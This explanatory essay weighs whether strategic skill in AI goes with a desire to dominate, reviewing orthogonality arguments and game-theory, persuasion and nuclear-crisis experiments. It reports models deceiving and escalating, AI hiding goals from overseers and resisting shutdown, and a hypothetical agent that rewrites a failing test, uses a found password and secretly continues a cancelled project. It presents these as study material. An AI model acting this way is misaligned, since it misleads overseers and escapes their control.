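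Hendrycks thinks selfishness spreads, meaning behaviour that helps an AI propagate at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. Suppose one company instructs its agents never to break the law and another instructs them only not to get caught. The second company's agents have more options. They may seldom break the law, but they will do better when breaking it is advantageous, and other companies will be tempted to copy them. By the same reasoning, agents that deceive people, gain power or avoid being switched off will tend to spread, and companies and armies that refuse to let such agents make decisions will lose to competitors that do.

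If Hendrycks is right, the same competition rewards both skill and bad motives in AI, so the two would go together. The link would remain even after correcting for where people see strategy.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but point out that dogs do too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have many more puppies than others. Yet most breeds are gentle with people, because breeders don't breed from dogs that bite. Blind selection, as in the wild, tends to produce selfishness, but when people do the selecting, the result depends on what they want. So far, people have decided which AI systems get built and released, and they mostly want helpful ones.

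Boudry and Friederich don't claim that breeding always produces something safe, since people have bred some dogs for viciousness and an army might do the same with AI. They also agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if AI systems "went feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money. Boudry (2025) makes the argument more plainly in *The Selfish Machine* and adds that thousands of years of domestication have not removed the instinct for self-preservation from sheep and pigs, which still struggle at the slaughterhouse. But those animals started with the instinct, and Boudry sees no reason to give it to an AI.

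Boudry and Friederich respond to the worry about markets by arguing that competition can make products safer. Airlines compete hard, and flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and an airline that neglects it risks its reputation. They make a similar argument about nuclear power, though they attribute part of its safety record to regulation. They concede that AI is harder to regulate than a reactor because it has many more uses and its makers understand it less well.

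Boudry and Friederich think this lack of understanding is an important difference for safety, but deny that it makes selection blind in the way that favours selfishness. People were breeding animals and crops long before anyone knew about DNA. However, breeders can select only for what they can detect. Boudry and Friederich themselves quote Darwin's remark that man "can act only on external and visible characters", and they mention potato breeders whose new varieties turned out to be poisonous. Similarly, the customers of a persuasive AI may never learn that it misled them, whereas passengers hear about plane crashes.

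El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when an audience selects the text a model is trained on. They had two small language models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Another model played the audience, as 20 different characters, and chose between two versions of each text. The researchers then trained Qwen and Llama on the winning versions. In a second method, they also trained them to predict the audience's comments. They told the models throughout to stay truthful.

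After the second kind of training, Qwen's social media posts beat those of the untrained model about 57.5 per cent of the time, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. Llama's sales pitches won about 56 per cent of the time, and misrepresentation rose from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent. The audience chose the texts it liked, and some happened to be false, though nobody had selected for lying.

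Contrary to the general pattern, disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent. With the first method, misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by more than half, but the pitches barely sold better, so the added dishonesty was not simply what better sales required. Most of the texts stayed honest. The experiment supports a limited version of Hendrycks's claim, that competition can increase deception even when people do the choosing, but it provides no evidence that competition creates a desire to dominate.

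### Language models in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Researchers can also put AI models into contests and compare them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but when the game repeats, the other player can retaliate.

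In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments of the repeated game. Most pitted models from OpenAI and Google against ten simple programs, starting with two copies of each player. After every phase, high-scoring players gained copies and low-scoring ones lost them, much as in Hendrycks's argument. The researchers also varied the chance that a match would end after each round.

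The best way to play depends on the chance of stopping. Suppose an opponent cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. With a 10 per cent chance of stopping and the tournaments' limit of 30 rounds, always cooperating earns about 29 points a match on average, and always defecting earns about 14. With a 75 per cent chance of stopping, cooperating earns about 4 points and defecting about 5.3. A player who cares only about points should therefore cooperate when the match is likely to be long and defect when it is likely to be short.

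Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to doing this. It cooperated 85 per cent of the time when the chance of stopping was 10 per cent, but only 2 per cent of the time when the chance was 75 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which the researchers considered a comparable model, cooperated 88 per cent of the time in the first case and 96 per cent in the second. In the short matches, Gemini grew from 2 copies to 16 out of 24, and the OpenAI model died out. In the long matches, the OpenAI model gained a copy and Gemini did not. So even this harsh form of selection favoured ruthlessness only when players were unlikely to meet again.

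Both models were instructed to maximise their score, so the OpenAI model may have differed in skill rather than character, playing badly rather than being kind. Payne and Alloui-Cros call it "hopeful" or "trusting" but acknowledge that it may have been naive. If so, the more skilled model was also the more ruthless one. But it was ruthless in following an instruction, and it cooperated 93 per cent of the time in a later tournament with long matches, where most of its opponents were as adaptable as it was.

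A larger study separates skill from cooperation more clearly. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. The models did about equally well at coordination, and their scores for strategic reasoning were fairly close. But their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37 per cent of the time in a single round.

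Those two extremes are not quite comparable, because the smaller models played each other as well as fixed programs, while the frontier models played only the programs. Even so, when an opponent had just cooperated, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 per cent of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2 per cent. Affonso ran each combination of game and opponent only once for the frontier models, and did not test different framings at scale.

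Which company developed a model predicted its cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability did, which suggests that training matters more than skill. But a company's models can change greatly between versions. Over successive versions, cooperation fell from 50 to 1.5 per cent in OpenAI's small models and rose from 8 to 57 per cent in Google's, roughly reversing the companies' positions in the 2025 tournaments.

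A high cooperation rate can also mislead, because a model may cooperate only while its opponent can retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round of a ten-round game, then never in the last, when retaliation was no longer possible. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but admits that it may not have taken into account that its opponent could no longer retaliate.

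Two other studies show how much a model's cooperation can depend on circumstances, which a single hostility score would hide. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), reasoning models from three companies had an average cooperation score of 91.2 with generous partners and 17.7 with extortionate ones. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds a model could see. In one game, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 per cent of the time when it saw one round and 25 per cent when it saw 80, while Gemma-3-12B almost always cooperated, however many it saw.

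### Three models in a nuclear crisis

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, moved from games played for points to simulated nuclear war. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. Every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action that could differ from it. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The software occasionally replaced a choice with a more extreme one to simulate an accident.

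Claude won 8 of its 12 games against other models, GPT-5.2 won 6 and Gemini won 4. All three used battlefield nuclear weapons in most of their games. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, once. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a choice that was already extreme.

Claude was the most skilful deceiver. At low levels of conflict, its actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time, which built trust. At middle levels, 70 per cent of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. Payne calls this deception spontaneous because nobody told the models to lie. But the game had them make a public announcement and a private choice every turn, which came close to prompting them to deceive.

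GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most with the situation. In games without a deadline it was restrained, using nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of them and losing every game against another model. In games with a deadline it used nuclear weapons every time and won 75 per cent. Its skill was presumably the same in both kinds of game. Payne notes that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole change.

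No model made a concession in any game, although eight of the options involved one. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 7 per cent of actions. Opponents backed down only a quarter of the time in response to nuclear strikes and threats. A nuclear crisis has Schelling's mixture of conflict and common interest, because both sides want to survive it, but the models often played as if only one side could gain.

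Much of this apparent hostility may come from how the games were set up. Payne cast the models as leaders in a confrontation, and some scenarios stated that backing down could lose them their allies. Claude, playing a declining power, wrote that it "cannot afford to appear weak". An AI may have no biological reason to care about prestige, but it can defend the prestige of a character it is playing. The games show that models will deceive and escalate when a contest rewards it, but not that they would seek out such a contest.

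Payne also had no human players for comparison, so it is unclear how people would have played. Payne does cite earlier work by Lamparth and colleagues, who found models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Mazarr (2026), in *AI as Strategist*, tried a small number of strategy scenarios on Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, and found that even models aware of the risk of escalation could get drawn into a spiral of moves and countermoves. Mazarr calls this evidence anecdotal.

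### A contest with the overseers

The argument that strategy seems hostile because people mostly see it in contests is reassuring only if an AI is not already in one. A misaligned AI may be in a contest with its overseers, who would probably retrain it or shut it down if they discovered its goals, and that could keep it from achieving them. If contests make gentle candidates run harsh advertisements, this one could lead an AI with no desire to dominate to deceive the people who control it. The same effect that explains hostility in human strategists would then be a reason to expect hostile behaviour from the AI.

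Boudry and Friederich consider a version of this objection, in which an AI that understood how people select AI systems might hide its selfishness to survive the selection. They agree that a selfish AI would do so, but reply that the objection assumes the selfishness it was supposed to explain. That is a fair answer to Hendrycks. But even an unselfish AI would have something to hide if it had a goal that its overseers would want to change, and such a goal could come from a flaw in training, without evolution. Boudry and Friederich set that possibility aside as outside their subject.

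A contest between an AI and its overseers would rarely be zero-sum. An AI and a company may both want a piece of software finished, even if they disagree about which shortcuts are acceptable. How much they conflict depends partly on how the overseers act. An AI that expected only a small correction after admitting a mistake would have less to gain by hiding it than one that expected to lose everything it was working towards.

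If there is such a contest, good behaviour at low stakes is weak evidence about behaviour at high stakes. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 spent 18 turns building a reputation for restraint, then launched a large nuclear attack on the next turn. Gemini had predicted a conventional response. Payne concludes that developers should test models under different time pressures and scenarios, because a model that otherwise looks safe may be dangerous when it faces a deadline.

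Models can also treat a situation as a contest when it isn't. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), AI agents worked on a shared objective and could help one another without any disadvantage to themselves. OpenAI's o3 talked of withholding help or using it as leverage in 39 per cent of its private thoughts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. Results alone would not have revealed this difference in attitude. GPT-4.1-mini also did badly, but it had almost no such thoughts and simply wasn't competent enough to do the job.

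## The orthogonality thesis and what follows from it

Intelligence test scores poorly predict how willing people are to exploit others, and language models with similar reasoning ability can differ widely in how much they cooperate. The orthogonality thesis is a broader claim about all possible agents. Bostrom's version is that an agent with "more or less any level of intelligence" could, at least in theory, have almost any final goal.

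Orthogonal means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. Bostrom imagined a graph with intelligence along one axis and final goals along the other, and a possible agent at almost every point. He used "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A machine could be extremely intelligent in this sense and still have no final goal except counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

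Bostrom preferred the word "intelligence" to "rationality" because some philosophers consider certain preferences irrational in themselves. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a man who cares about future pain in the ordinary way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would therefore choose agony on a Tuesday over slight pain on any other day. Bostrom takes no side on whether this man is irrational. The thesis requires only that the man could still be an excellent planner.

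The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. An intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

### Weaker and stronger versions

Bostrom's Oxford colleague Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. Its exceptions include goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals that are too complicated to use. For example, an agent that needed twenty years to check what its goal was could not get much done. Armstrong therefore defends a narrower claim, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any goal outside these exceptions. For AI systems that people could actually build, he claims only that high intelligence constrains an agent's possible final goals extremely little.

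One of Armstrong's arguments starts with an "oracle", a superintelligent AI that does nothing but answer questions accurately. Someone could connect it to a second AI with only human-level ability but a goal of its own. The second AI would ask the oracle what each possible action would cause, then take the action that best served its goal. Together they would act as a superintelligent agent with that goal. Anyone who thinks a particular goal is incompatible with high intelligence has to explain why nobody could build the oracle or why the connection would fail.

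The argument assumes that people could give the human-level AI any goal they liked. In support, Armstrong points to the range of motives among humans, from religious saints to serial killers, and assumes that if a person can have a goal, a human-level AI could have it too. Some people have wanted power over others for its own sake, so by this reasoning somebody could build an AI that wants it, and could equally build one that doesn't.

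Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, gives a bolder version in *Orthogonality Thesis*. He first states a weak form much like Armstrong's, that for any achievable goal, some possible agent pursues it. The strong form adds that this agent needs no special complication. Suppose aliens offered people a million dollars for every paperclip they made. People would have no unusual difficulty working out how to make many. An agent that simply wanted paperclips would face the same practical problem, so it could be at least as good at solving it. The strong form would be false if, for example, an agent could keep wanting paperclips only if it wasn't intelligent enough to notice how pointless they were.

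Yudkowsky was about 99 per cent confident in the orthogonality thesis. In a discussion attached to Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, called that far too high, though he considered a relaxed version of the thesis very likely. He thought the thesis might fail if systems that simply want to reproduce and expand their own influence have a fundamental advantage over the rest. This possibility matters most for the link between skill and a desire to dominate, because the most capable systems would then tend to want influence for its own sake. Christiano also thought that if an advanced AI could not pursue some goal, that goal was more likely to be human values than making paperclips.

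Whether he is right depends on how much an agent loses by seeking influence only as a means. Arbital compares fetching milk in order to drink it with fetching milk for its own sake. The first isn't much harder than the second. If the same is true of influence, an agent that wants it only for the sake of paperclips would be nearly as good at getting it as an agent that wants nothing else. Christiano's standard was stricter, since he wanted the gap to shrink towards zero as systems improved. No experiment has settled how large the gap is, but a small one would matter mainly if many AI systems competed for a long time.

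### Possible, easy and likely

Many people use "orthogonal" to mean "unrelated", which makes it easy to read more into the thesis than Bostrom put there. Discussions of it often run three claims together:

- **Possibility:** any level of intelligence can go with any final goal.
- **Equal difficulty:** no such pairing is harder to build than another.
- **Independence:** among the systems people actually train, how skilled a system is gives no information about its goals.

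Bostrom claims that a highly intelligent AI could in principle have almost any goal, but not that every goal would be equally easy to give it. He thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, like counting sand, than one with human-like values. He adds in a footnote that even if people knew how to build a superintelligence, it might not be easy to give it a particular goal. Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis is about how hard a finished agent would find it to pursue its goal, not how hard its developers would find it to instil that goal, though it can sound like a claim that all goals are equally easy to instil.

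The post *orthogonality is expensive* discusses Beren's argument for expecting some combinations of intelligence and goals to be harder to build than others. A system that could take on any goal would have to be completely general, which would require prohibitive resources. A more specialised system can save effort by reusing what it has learned about common patterns. Designers will therefore compromise between generality and specialisation, and an AI's skills will partly depend on the goals it learned them for. For example, most of what makes a chess engine good at chess would be useless if somebody changed its goal to winning at poker.

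Independence is a statistical claim. Let P(goal) be the share of all trained systems that have a certain goal, and P(goal | skill) the share of systems at a certain level of skill that have it. Independence means that, for every goal and every level of skill,

P(goal | skill) = P(goal).

The orthogonality thesis says only that an agent could exist with almost any pairing of intelligence and goals. Intelligence and goals could still be correlated, just as tall men are heavier on average even though a man of almost any height can weigh 80 kilograms.

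The same is true of skill and a desire to dominate. Suppose developers train 1,000 systems, of which 500 are skilled strategists and 100 want to dominate people. The table gives three hypothetical ways those 100 could be divided between the skilled strategists and the rest.

| Situation | Skilled systems that want to dominate | Unskilled systems that want to dominate | Share of all systems | Share of skilled systems |
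|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill makes no difference | 50 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 10% | 10% |
| Skilled systems want it less | 1 of 500 | 99 of 500 | 10% | 0.2% |
| Skilled systems want it more | 99 of 500 | 1 of 500 | 10% | 19.8% |

Every row includes both skilled and unskilled systems, with and without the desire to dominate. The possibility claim is therefore true in all three rows, but the independence claim is true only in the first. Accepting Bostrom's thesis doesn't establish which row describes real AI.

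Even if skill and the desire to dominate were independent, that would not show that skilled systems are dangerous. The two could be independent whether 900 of 1,000 systems wanted to dominate people or only one did. People sometimes argue that a highly capable AI would almost certainly have a bad goal because most possible goals would be bad for humanity, but this treats training as a random draw from all possible goals. Armstrong instead expects a particular team to use particular methods to aim at a narrow range of goals, though it may miss. He thinks the orthogonality thesis is mainly a warning to designers that intelligence alone does not guarantee good goals.

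Skill and dispositions are probably not completely independent in the systems people train. Training that improves a model's skill adjusts the same parameters that determine its dispositions, so it can change both. In El and Zou's experiment, for example, some models became both more persuasive and less honest. Skill and dispositions can also be correlated without either affecting the other. If the richest companies trained the most skilled models and also tested them most carefully, skilled models would behave better on average, but a careless company could still build a skilled and dangerous one.

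Bostrom thought people could often predict an AI's goals. They might know what its designers were trying to achieve and how competent those designers were, or know that it began as a digital copy of a human brain and so might have inherited human motives. Language models learn from human writing, so although they are not copies of brains, their dispositions may be much closer to human ones than a random draw from all possible goals would be.

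### Neither ruthless nor kind by nature

If high intelligence can go with almost any final goal, an AI can be skilled at strategy without wanting to dominate. In *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science extract from a 2018 book, Pinker wrote that an AI could think like the shmoos, comic-strip creatures who use considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat. In Scientific American, LeCun and Zador wrote that intelligence does not produce a drive for domination any more than horns do.

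By the same reasoning, strategic skill need not make an AI benevolent. Yudkowsky rejects the prediction that every AI will end up pursuing only its own survival. He also rejects the prediction that an AI built to make paperclips will see how stupid that goal is and decide to value all sapient life. He thinks people can build a nice AI, but if they try and fail, the AI will not become nice on its own. Armstrong illustrates the point with an online commenter's question about how good at chess a computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry.

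Pinker therefore cannot use the thesis to dismiss ruthless AI and then rely on intelligence to make AI considerate. He comes close to doing so in Popular Science. He defines intelligence much as Bostrom does, as the ability to find new means of attaining a goal, and calls the goals "extraneous" to it. But he finds it absurd that an AI would flood a town because somebody told it to maintain the water level behind a dam. He says that balancing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means are part of intelligence itself.

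A very intelligent AI could understand that the dam's owners did not want a flood without giving their wish any weight. It would spare the town only if it had a goal that the flood would interfere with, such as doing what the owners meant. Developers do train AI assistants to follow people's intended meaning, so Pinker may well be right about how such a system would behave, though the reason would be its training and not its intelligence alone.

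LeCun and Zador make a similar leap when they write in Scientific American that intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it". That is true, but by the same argument intelligence can also serve a goal that nobody meant to set.

### Why the thesis does not settle whether an AI would escape

The orthogonality thesis covers only final goals. Armstrong explicitly excludes instrumental goals because he considers them merely tools for achieving final ones. Bostrom covers them in a separate thesis, instrumental convergence. An AI that wants only to count sand has no desire to dominate anyone but, like Omohundro's chess robot, it might still resist being switched off.

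Pinker passed over this distinction in his essay in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015). He asked whether an AI would deliberately disable its safeguards and replied, "Why would it want to?" He then explained that intelligence does not bring a wish to depose one's masters. But the sand-counter might disable a safeguard without any such wish, if the safeguard was going to stop it counting.

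Pinker and Bostrom can therefore both accept the orthogonality thesis and still disagree about whether AI systems would escape human control. Pinker may be right that AI systems will leave their safeguards alone, because developers may give them goals that escape would not serve, or build safeguards they cannot get around. But he needs an argument like one of these, because his conclusion does not follow from the orthogonality thesis.

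### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for AI risk relies on an ambiguity in the word "intelligence". In their reconstruction, the first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. The conclusion is that such an AI could end humanity's existence. They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

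In the orthogonality thesis, "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal, but in the premise about losing control it means general intelligence, the broad kind that humans have. An argument that changes the meaning of a word halfway through is invalid, so Müller and Cannon try using one meaning throughout.

Müller and Cannon don't see how an AI with only instrumental intelligence would become dangerous. The best chess programs already play better than any human but contain no knowledge of the world beyond the board. Müller and Cannon compare such a program to a foot soldier, who carries out orders well within a fixed task, whereas a general has to keep reconsidering what the task is and may give up a battle to win the war. In their view, an AI would need the general's breadth of view to threaten humanity.

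Müller and Cannon ask why an AI with that breadth would never question its goal. People reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, so a more intelligent being should be able to do the same. They imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. For the risk argument to work, this system must be able to realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off, and that dominating the world would improve its chances. Yet it must never realise that some things are more important than winning at Go, a limit that Müller and Cannon find arbitrary.

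In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung replies that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals but would usually have no motive to change them. If it wants only paperclips, giving up that goal would lead to fewer paperclips, which is bad by the only standard it has. Yudkowsky makes the same point with a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi would refuse it because he does not want people to die. A machine that wanted only paperclips would refuse to become kind for the same reason.

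This makes the distinction that Müller and Cannon object to look much less arbitrary. A power cut would affect whether the system wins at Go, but the fact that some things matter more than Go would not, so the system could understand that fact perfectly well and still play its next move.

The reply works less well for agents that resemble people, who do change their goals. Dung suggests that humans' final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise. But people on hunger strike may put a political cause ahead of food, and people do take up and abandon political causes. Dung also suggests that AI may simply differ from humans in this way. Bostrom offers a more helpful explanation, that people may let their goals drift because they don't know precisely what those goals are. If so, an AI with one clear goal would probably keep it, but an AI that had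 picked up a jumble of vague goals from human writing might not.

If Müller and Cannon are right, an AI clever enough to be dangerous could also question a desire to dominate people, and might give it up. But they also think a superintelligence might conclude that human extinction would be ethically best, though they add that this might not involve harming anyone. And their imagined Go player sees world domination as a way to win, so it could still have a reason to dominate even if it lost any desire to do so for its own sake.

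Dung's reply implies that an AI that somehow acquired a desire to dominate during training would have no motive to get rid of it, however intelligent it became. It also implies that an AI without that desire would have no motive to acquire it.

### Can an AI learn everything except ethics?

In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), the philosopher Peter Railton gives a different reason to think that skill and goals are connected. He suggests that learning about the world and learning to respond to ethical concerns have a common root. If so, it would be hard to remove an advanced AI's ethical sensitivity without damaging its general intelligence.

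The argument begins with the observation that much of human intelligence is social. People solve hard problems by pooling what they know, which requires trusting others and working out what they want. Infants have to trust people before they have evidence that trust is justified, because otherwise they could never collect the evidence. They also help strangers without being promised a reward. In the process they learn what hurts people and what is fair, often without instruction. Three- and four-year-olds will object to an adult's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair. Railton expects that AI systems could learn ethics in much the same way, by living and working with people.

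Railton also points to brain imaging, which suggests that ethical judgement relies on the same brain network as memory, imagining the future and inferring what others think. Psychopaths, who respond poorly to ethical concerns, also tend to have problems with attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes. But the link Michels found between psychopathy and lower intelligence is far too weak to suggest that people must be ethical to be clever.

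Some Machiavellian people are intelligent and successful, which is harder for this view to explain. Railton replies that they exploit communities of knowledge that other people built, and that it takes cooperative people to build one. For example, self-driving cars that shared their data would learn to drive safely much faster than cars that each kept their data for competitive advantage.

Of the philosophical objections, this one offers the most hope about the desire to dominate. Railton argues that a cooperative society will probably, in the long run, know more and adapt more readily than one in which a few suppress the rest. Superintelligent machines should be able to see that people are more valuable as partners than as "peons or fodder". On this view, a desire to dominate would be a handicap, and the most capable systems would tend not to have it.

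However, an AI that cooperates because people are useful has a reason to cooperate only while they remain useful. It might eventually learn as much from thousands of copies of itself as from people. It would then lose very little by wanting to dominate people, and it could still cooperate closely with its copies. Affonso found that models with similar strategic ability differ greatly in how much they cooperate, which also counts against a tight connection between skill and ethics, though cooperating in a game is only a rough indication of ethical sensitivity.

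Ethical sensitivity would not guarantee obedience either. Railton wants AI systems to be able to refuse harmful commands and question the goals people give them, as small children do. Such an AI might resist its overseers when it thought they were doing something wrong, even if it had no desire to dominate anybody.

### Knowing what is right and caring about it

Dung answers Railton by separating moral understanding from moral motivation. A superintelligence might write the best papers on ethics and give the best moral advice, yet not care about acting morally. The answer rests on the premise that an agent acts only on considerations that bear on goals it already has. Dung adds that refuting the orthogonality thesis would require showing that an agent needs certain final goals to have or learn certain abilities.

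This is a little unfair to Railton, who comes close to claiming that. Railton's infants both understand cooperation and are disposed to cooperate, and they would learn much less without that disposition. A better answer is that an agent can cooperate while it learns without valuing cooperation for its own sake. Language models also learn a great deal by predicting text that cooperative people have already written, without having to win anybody's trust. Even if Railton is right, the argument concerns how AI is likely to turn out, so it counts against the independence claim but not against the possibility claim, as Dung acknowledges.

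Another objection, which Dung attributes to the mathematician Olle Häggström, comes from moral philosophy. Suppose there are objective moral truths and a superintelligence would know them. Suppose also that nobody can sincerely judge an action to be right without being motivated to do it, a view called moral internalism. It seems to follow that a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. A post called *the domain of orthogonality* similarly argues that if moral truths motivate anyone who understands them, they rule out a large part of Bostrom's graph.

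These premises have respectable support. In a 2020 survey, about 65 per cent of philosophers who specialise in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. Dung warns that the same people may not hold both views, since those who believe in objective moral truths seem more likely to reject internalism.

Dung's main reply is that internalism concerns what counts as a sincere moral judgement, and so does not predict how anybody will behave. A professor of ethics might be able to explain exactly why cruelty is wrong but feel no reluctance to be cruel. Internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist, but they say that the professor isn't really making a moral judgement when calling cruelty wrong. Similarly, an AI that wanted to dominate people might give an excellent lecture on the evils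 of tyranny. An internalist could conclude that the lecture was insincere, but the AI would still want to dominate people.

Bostrom suggested that an AI might be a superb planner but lack the faculty needed to grasp moral truths fully. Nobody can show that such truths would never motivate an AI, but it would be unwise to rely on them. They would restrain an AI only if several disputed premises were all true and the resulting motivation were strong enough to outweigh its other goals.

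Dung also cites evidence from reinforcement learning, in which developers can train a system to do well on almost any scoring rule, sensible or not. Some video game agents have learned to move in circles forever because that collects more points than playing the game properly. These agents are highly skilled at something pointless, and their skill does not lead them to do something better.

This evidence is limited because a model can learn habits that earn a high score without coming to value the score itself. The skills in these examples are also narrow, and Dung leaves open whether an equally wide variety of scoring rules could produce a system able to do a broad range of complex real-world tasks. If only a few could, broad skill would narrow the range of goals that trained AI systems are likely to have.

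## Whether skill at long tasks brings goals of its own

Even if an intelligent AI could have almost any final goal, it may need some goal to finish long and difficult jobs. The best-known argument for this comes from Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that opposes building superintelligence. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Yudkowsky write that an AI capable of impressive enough feats will usually end up wanting things. If so, strategic skill brings a kind of wanting with it, at least when the strategy has to work over weeks or months.

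### Wanting without feeling

Soares uses "want" in a behavioural sense: a system wants an outcome if it reliably brings it about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. A paper boat drifting down a stream towards a lake doesn't want to get there, because a fallen branch would stop it for good. A satnav works out a new route after every wrong turn, so the satnav and an obedient driver together want to reach the address.

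Long tasks run into problems that nobody foresaw, so developers cannot give an AI a prepared response to each one. An AI that still finishes must notice when it is off course and find another way, which is what it means to want something in the behavioural sense. Developers who select AI systems for finishing long tasks therefore select systems that want things in this sense, whether or not they intend to.

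Some invented numbers show how strong this selection could be. Suppose each step of a task has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong. An agent that can't recover from failures will finish a 200-step task about 13 per cent of the time (0.99²⁰⁰), while one that recovers from 95 per cent of its failures will finish about 90 per cent of the time. With 1,000 steps, the second agent succeeds 61 per cent of the time and the first about 4 times in 100,000.

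Soares's argument is hard to fault, partly because so much of it follows from the definition of wanting. But wanting in this sense can be very narrow. The satnav finds a new route when a road is closed or the driver misses an exit, yet does nothing to stop the driver from switching it off. An AI could likewise be excellent at solving technical problems without treating people's decisions as problems to solve. The argument is worrying only if the skill is general, so that an AI good at overcoming obstacles will also try to overcome the people who get in its way.

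### A week-long software project

AI agents already do long jobs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, the programmer Jarred Sumner (2026) describes moving Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, to another programming language. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and Anthropic's Claude did the work in 11 days, supervised by one engineer. The post discloses that Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so this is a company's account of its own product.

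Part of the persistence came from how people set up the project. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) points out that it used trial runs and adversarial review, in which a reviewer looks for faults in the work. A model that fixes a mistake because a reviewer complained is less persistent than the whole system of models, checks and people.

Persistence can become hard to tell from a goal of the agent's own. In a hypothetical project, a company asks an agent to translate a large program within a week. On Monday the translated code won't run, and the agent fixes it. On Tuesday it finds that a component is missing and writes a replacement. On Wednesday the disk fills up, so it deletes its own temporary files. All of these steps show ordinary competence.

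On Thursday one test keeps failing. The agent could report the failure, or it could rewrite the test so that the faulty code passes. On Friday its access to a server expires, and it finds a colleague's password in an old file. People put these obstacles there for a reason, unlike the full disk, but an agent that rewrites the test and uses the password treats these checks the same way.

Even that would not show what the agent wanted. It might have misjudged what the company would allow, or it might want the project finished whatever the company thinks. We would learn more on Saturday, when the manager cancels the project. An agent that wanted only to do what the company asked would then have no reason to continue, while one that had come to want the translation for its own sake would have a reason to carry on in secret or argue that the manager had made a mistake.

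These two agents could behave identically from Monday to Wednesday. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post about how training shapes motives, makes the general point that very similar behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes when an AI is in use, depending on what motivated that behaviour. So although a record of finished projects is good evidence that an agent pursues something, it is poor evidence of what the agent would do if someone cancelled its next project.

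Agents also lose track of their goals. According to *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), they drift during long tasks, through steps that each look plausible at the time. Developers have agents divide the work into subgoals and check the result before declaring it finished. But agents don't always follow their plans, and a check may reveal the problem only after the agent has wasted a lot of work. The paper proposes a second agent, trained to notice drift and correct it during the task.

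*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested how firmly agents hold to a goal in a simulation where they had to maximise profits for a hedge fund. Recent models mostly kept to the goal under pressure to abandon it. But when given a record of a weaker agent drifting from the goal, they often drifted too and failed to correct course. This suggests that an agent's working goal depends heavily on the text in its context, and not only on what training fixed in its parameters.

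That is partly reassuring, because people can read and change the text. However, the paper warns that an agent prone to drift could mistake an instrumental goal for its main one. Deceptive agents are currently less dangerous because agents can't stick to a goal for long, so developers who fix drift to make an agent more reliable on week-long projects may also make it better at keeping up a deception for that long.

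### Wanting what the user wants

Christiano, the safety researcher who doubted the strongest claims for the orthogonality thesis, is associated with the reply that an AI may want only what its user asks it to want. On the software project, its goal would then be the company's goal, and would change when the company's instructions did. Soares's defenders can accept this, because an AI that wants what its prompt specifies still wants something. They worry that an AI trained more heavily for results may stop taking its goals from its instructions.

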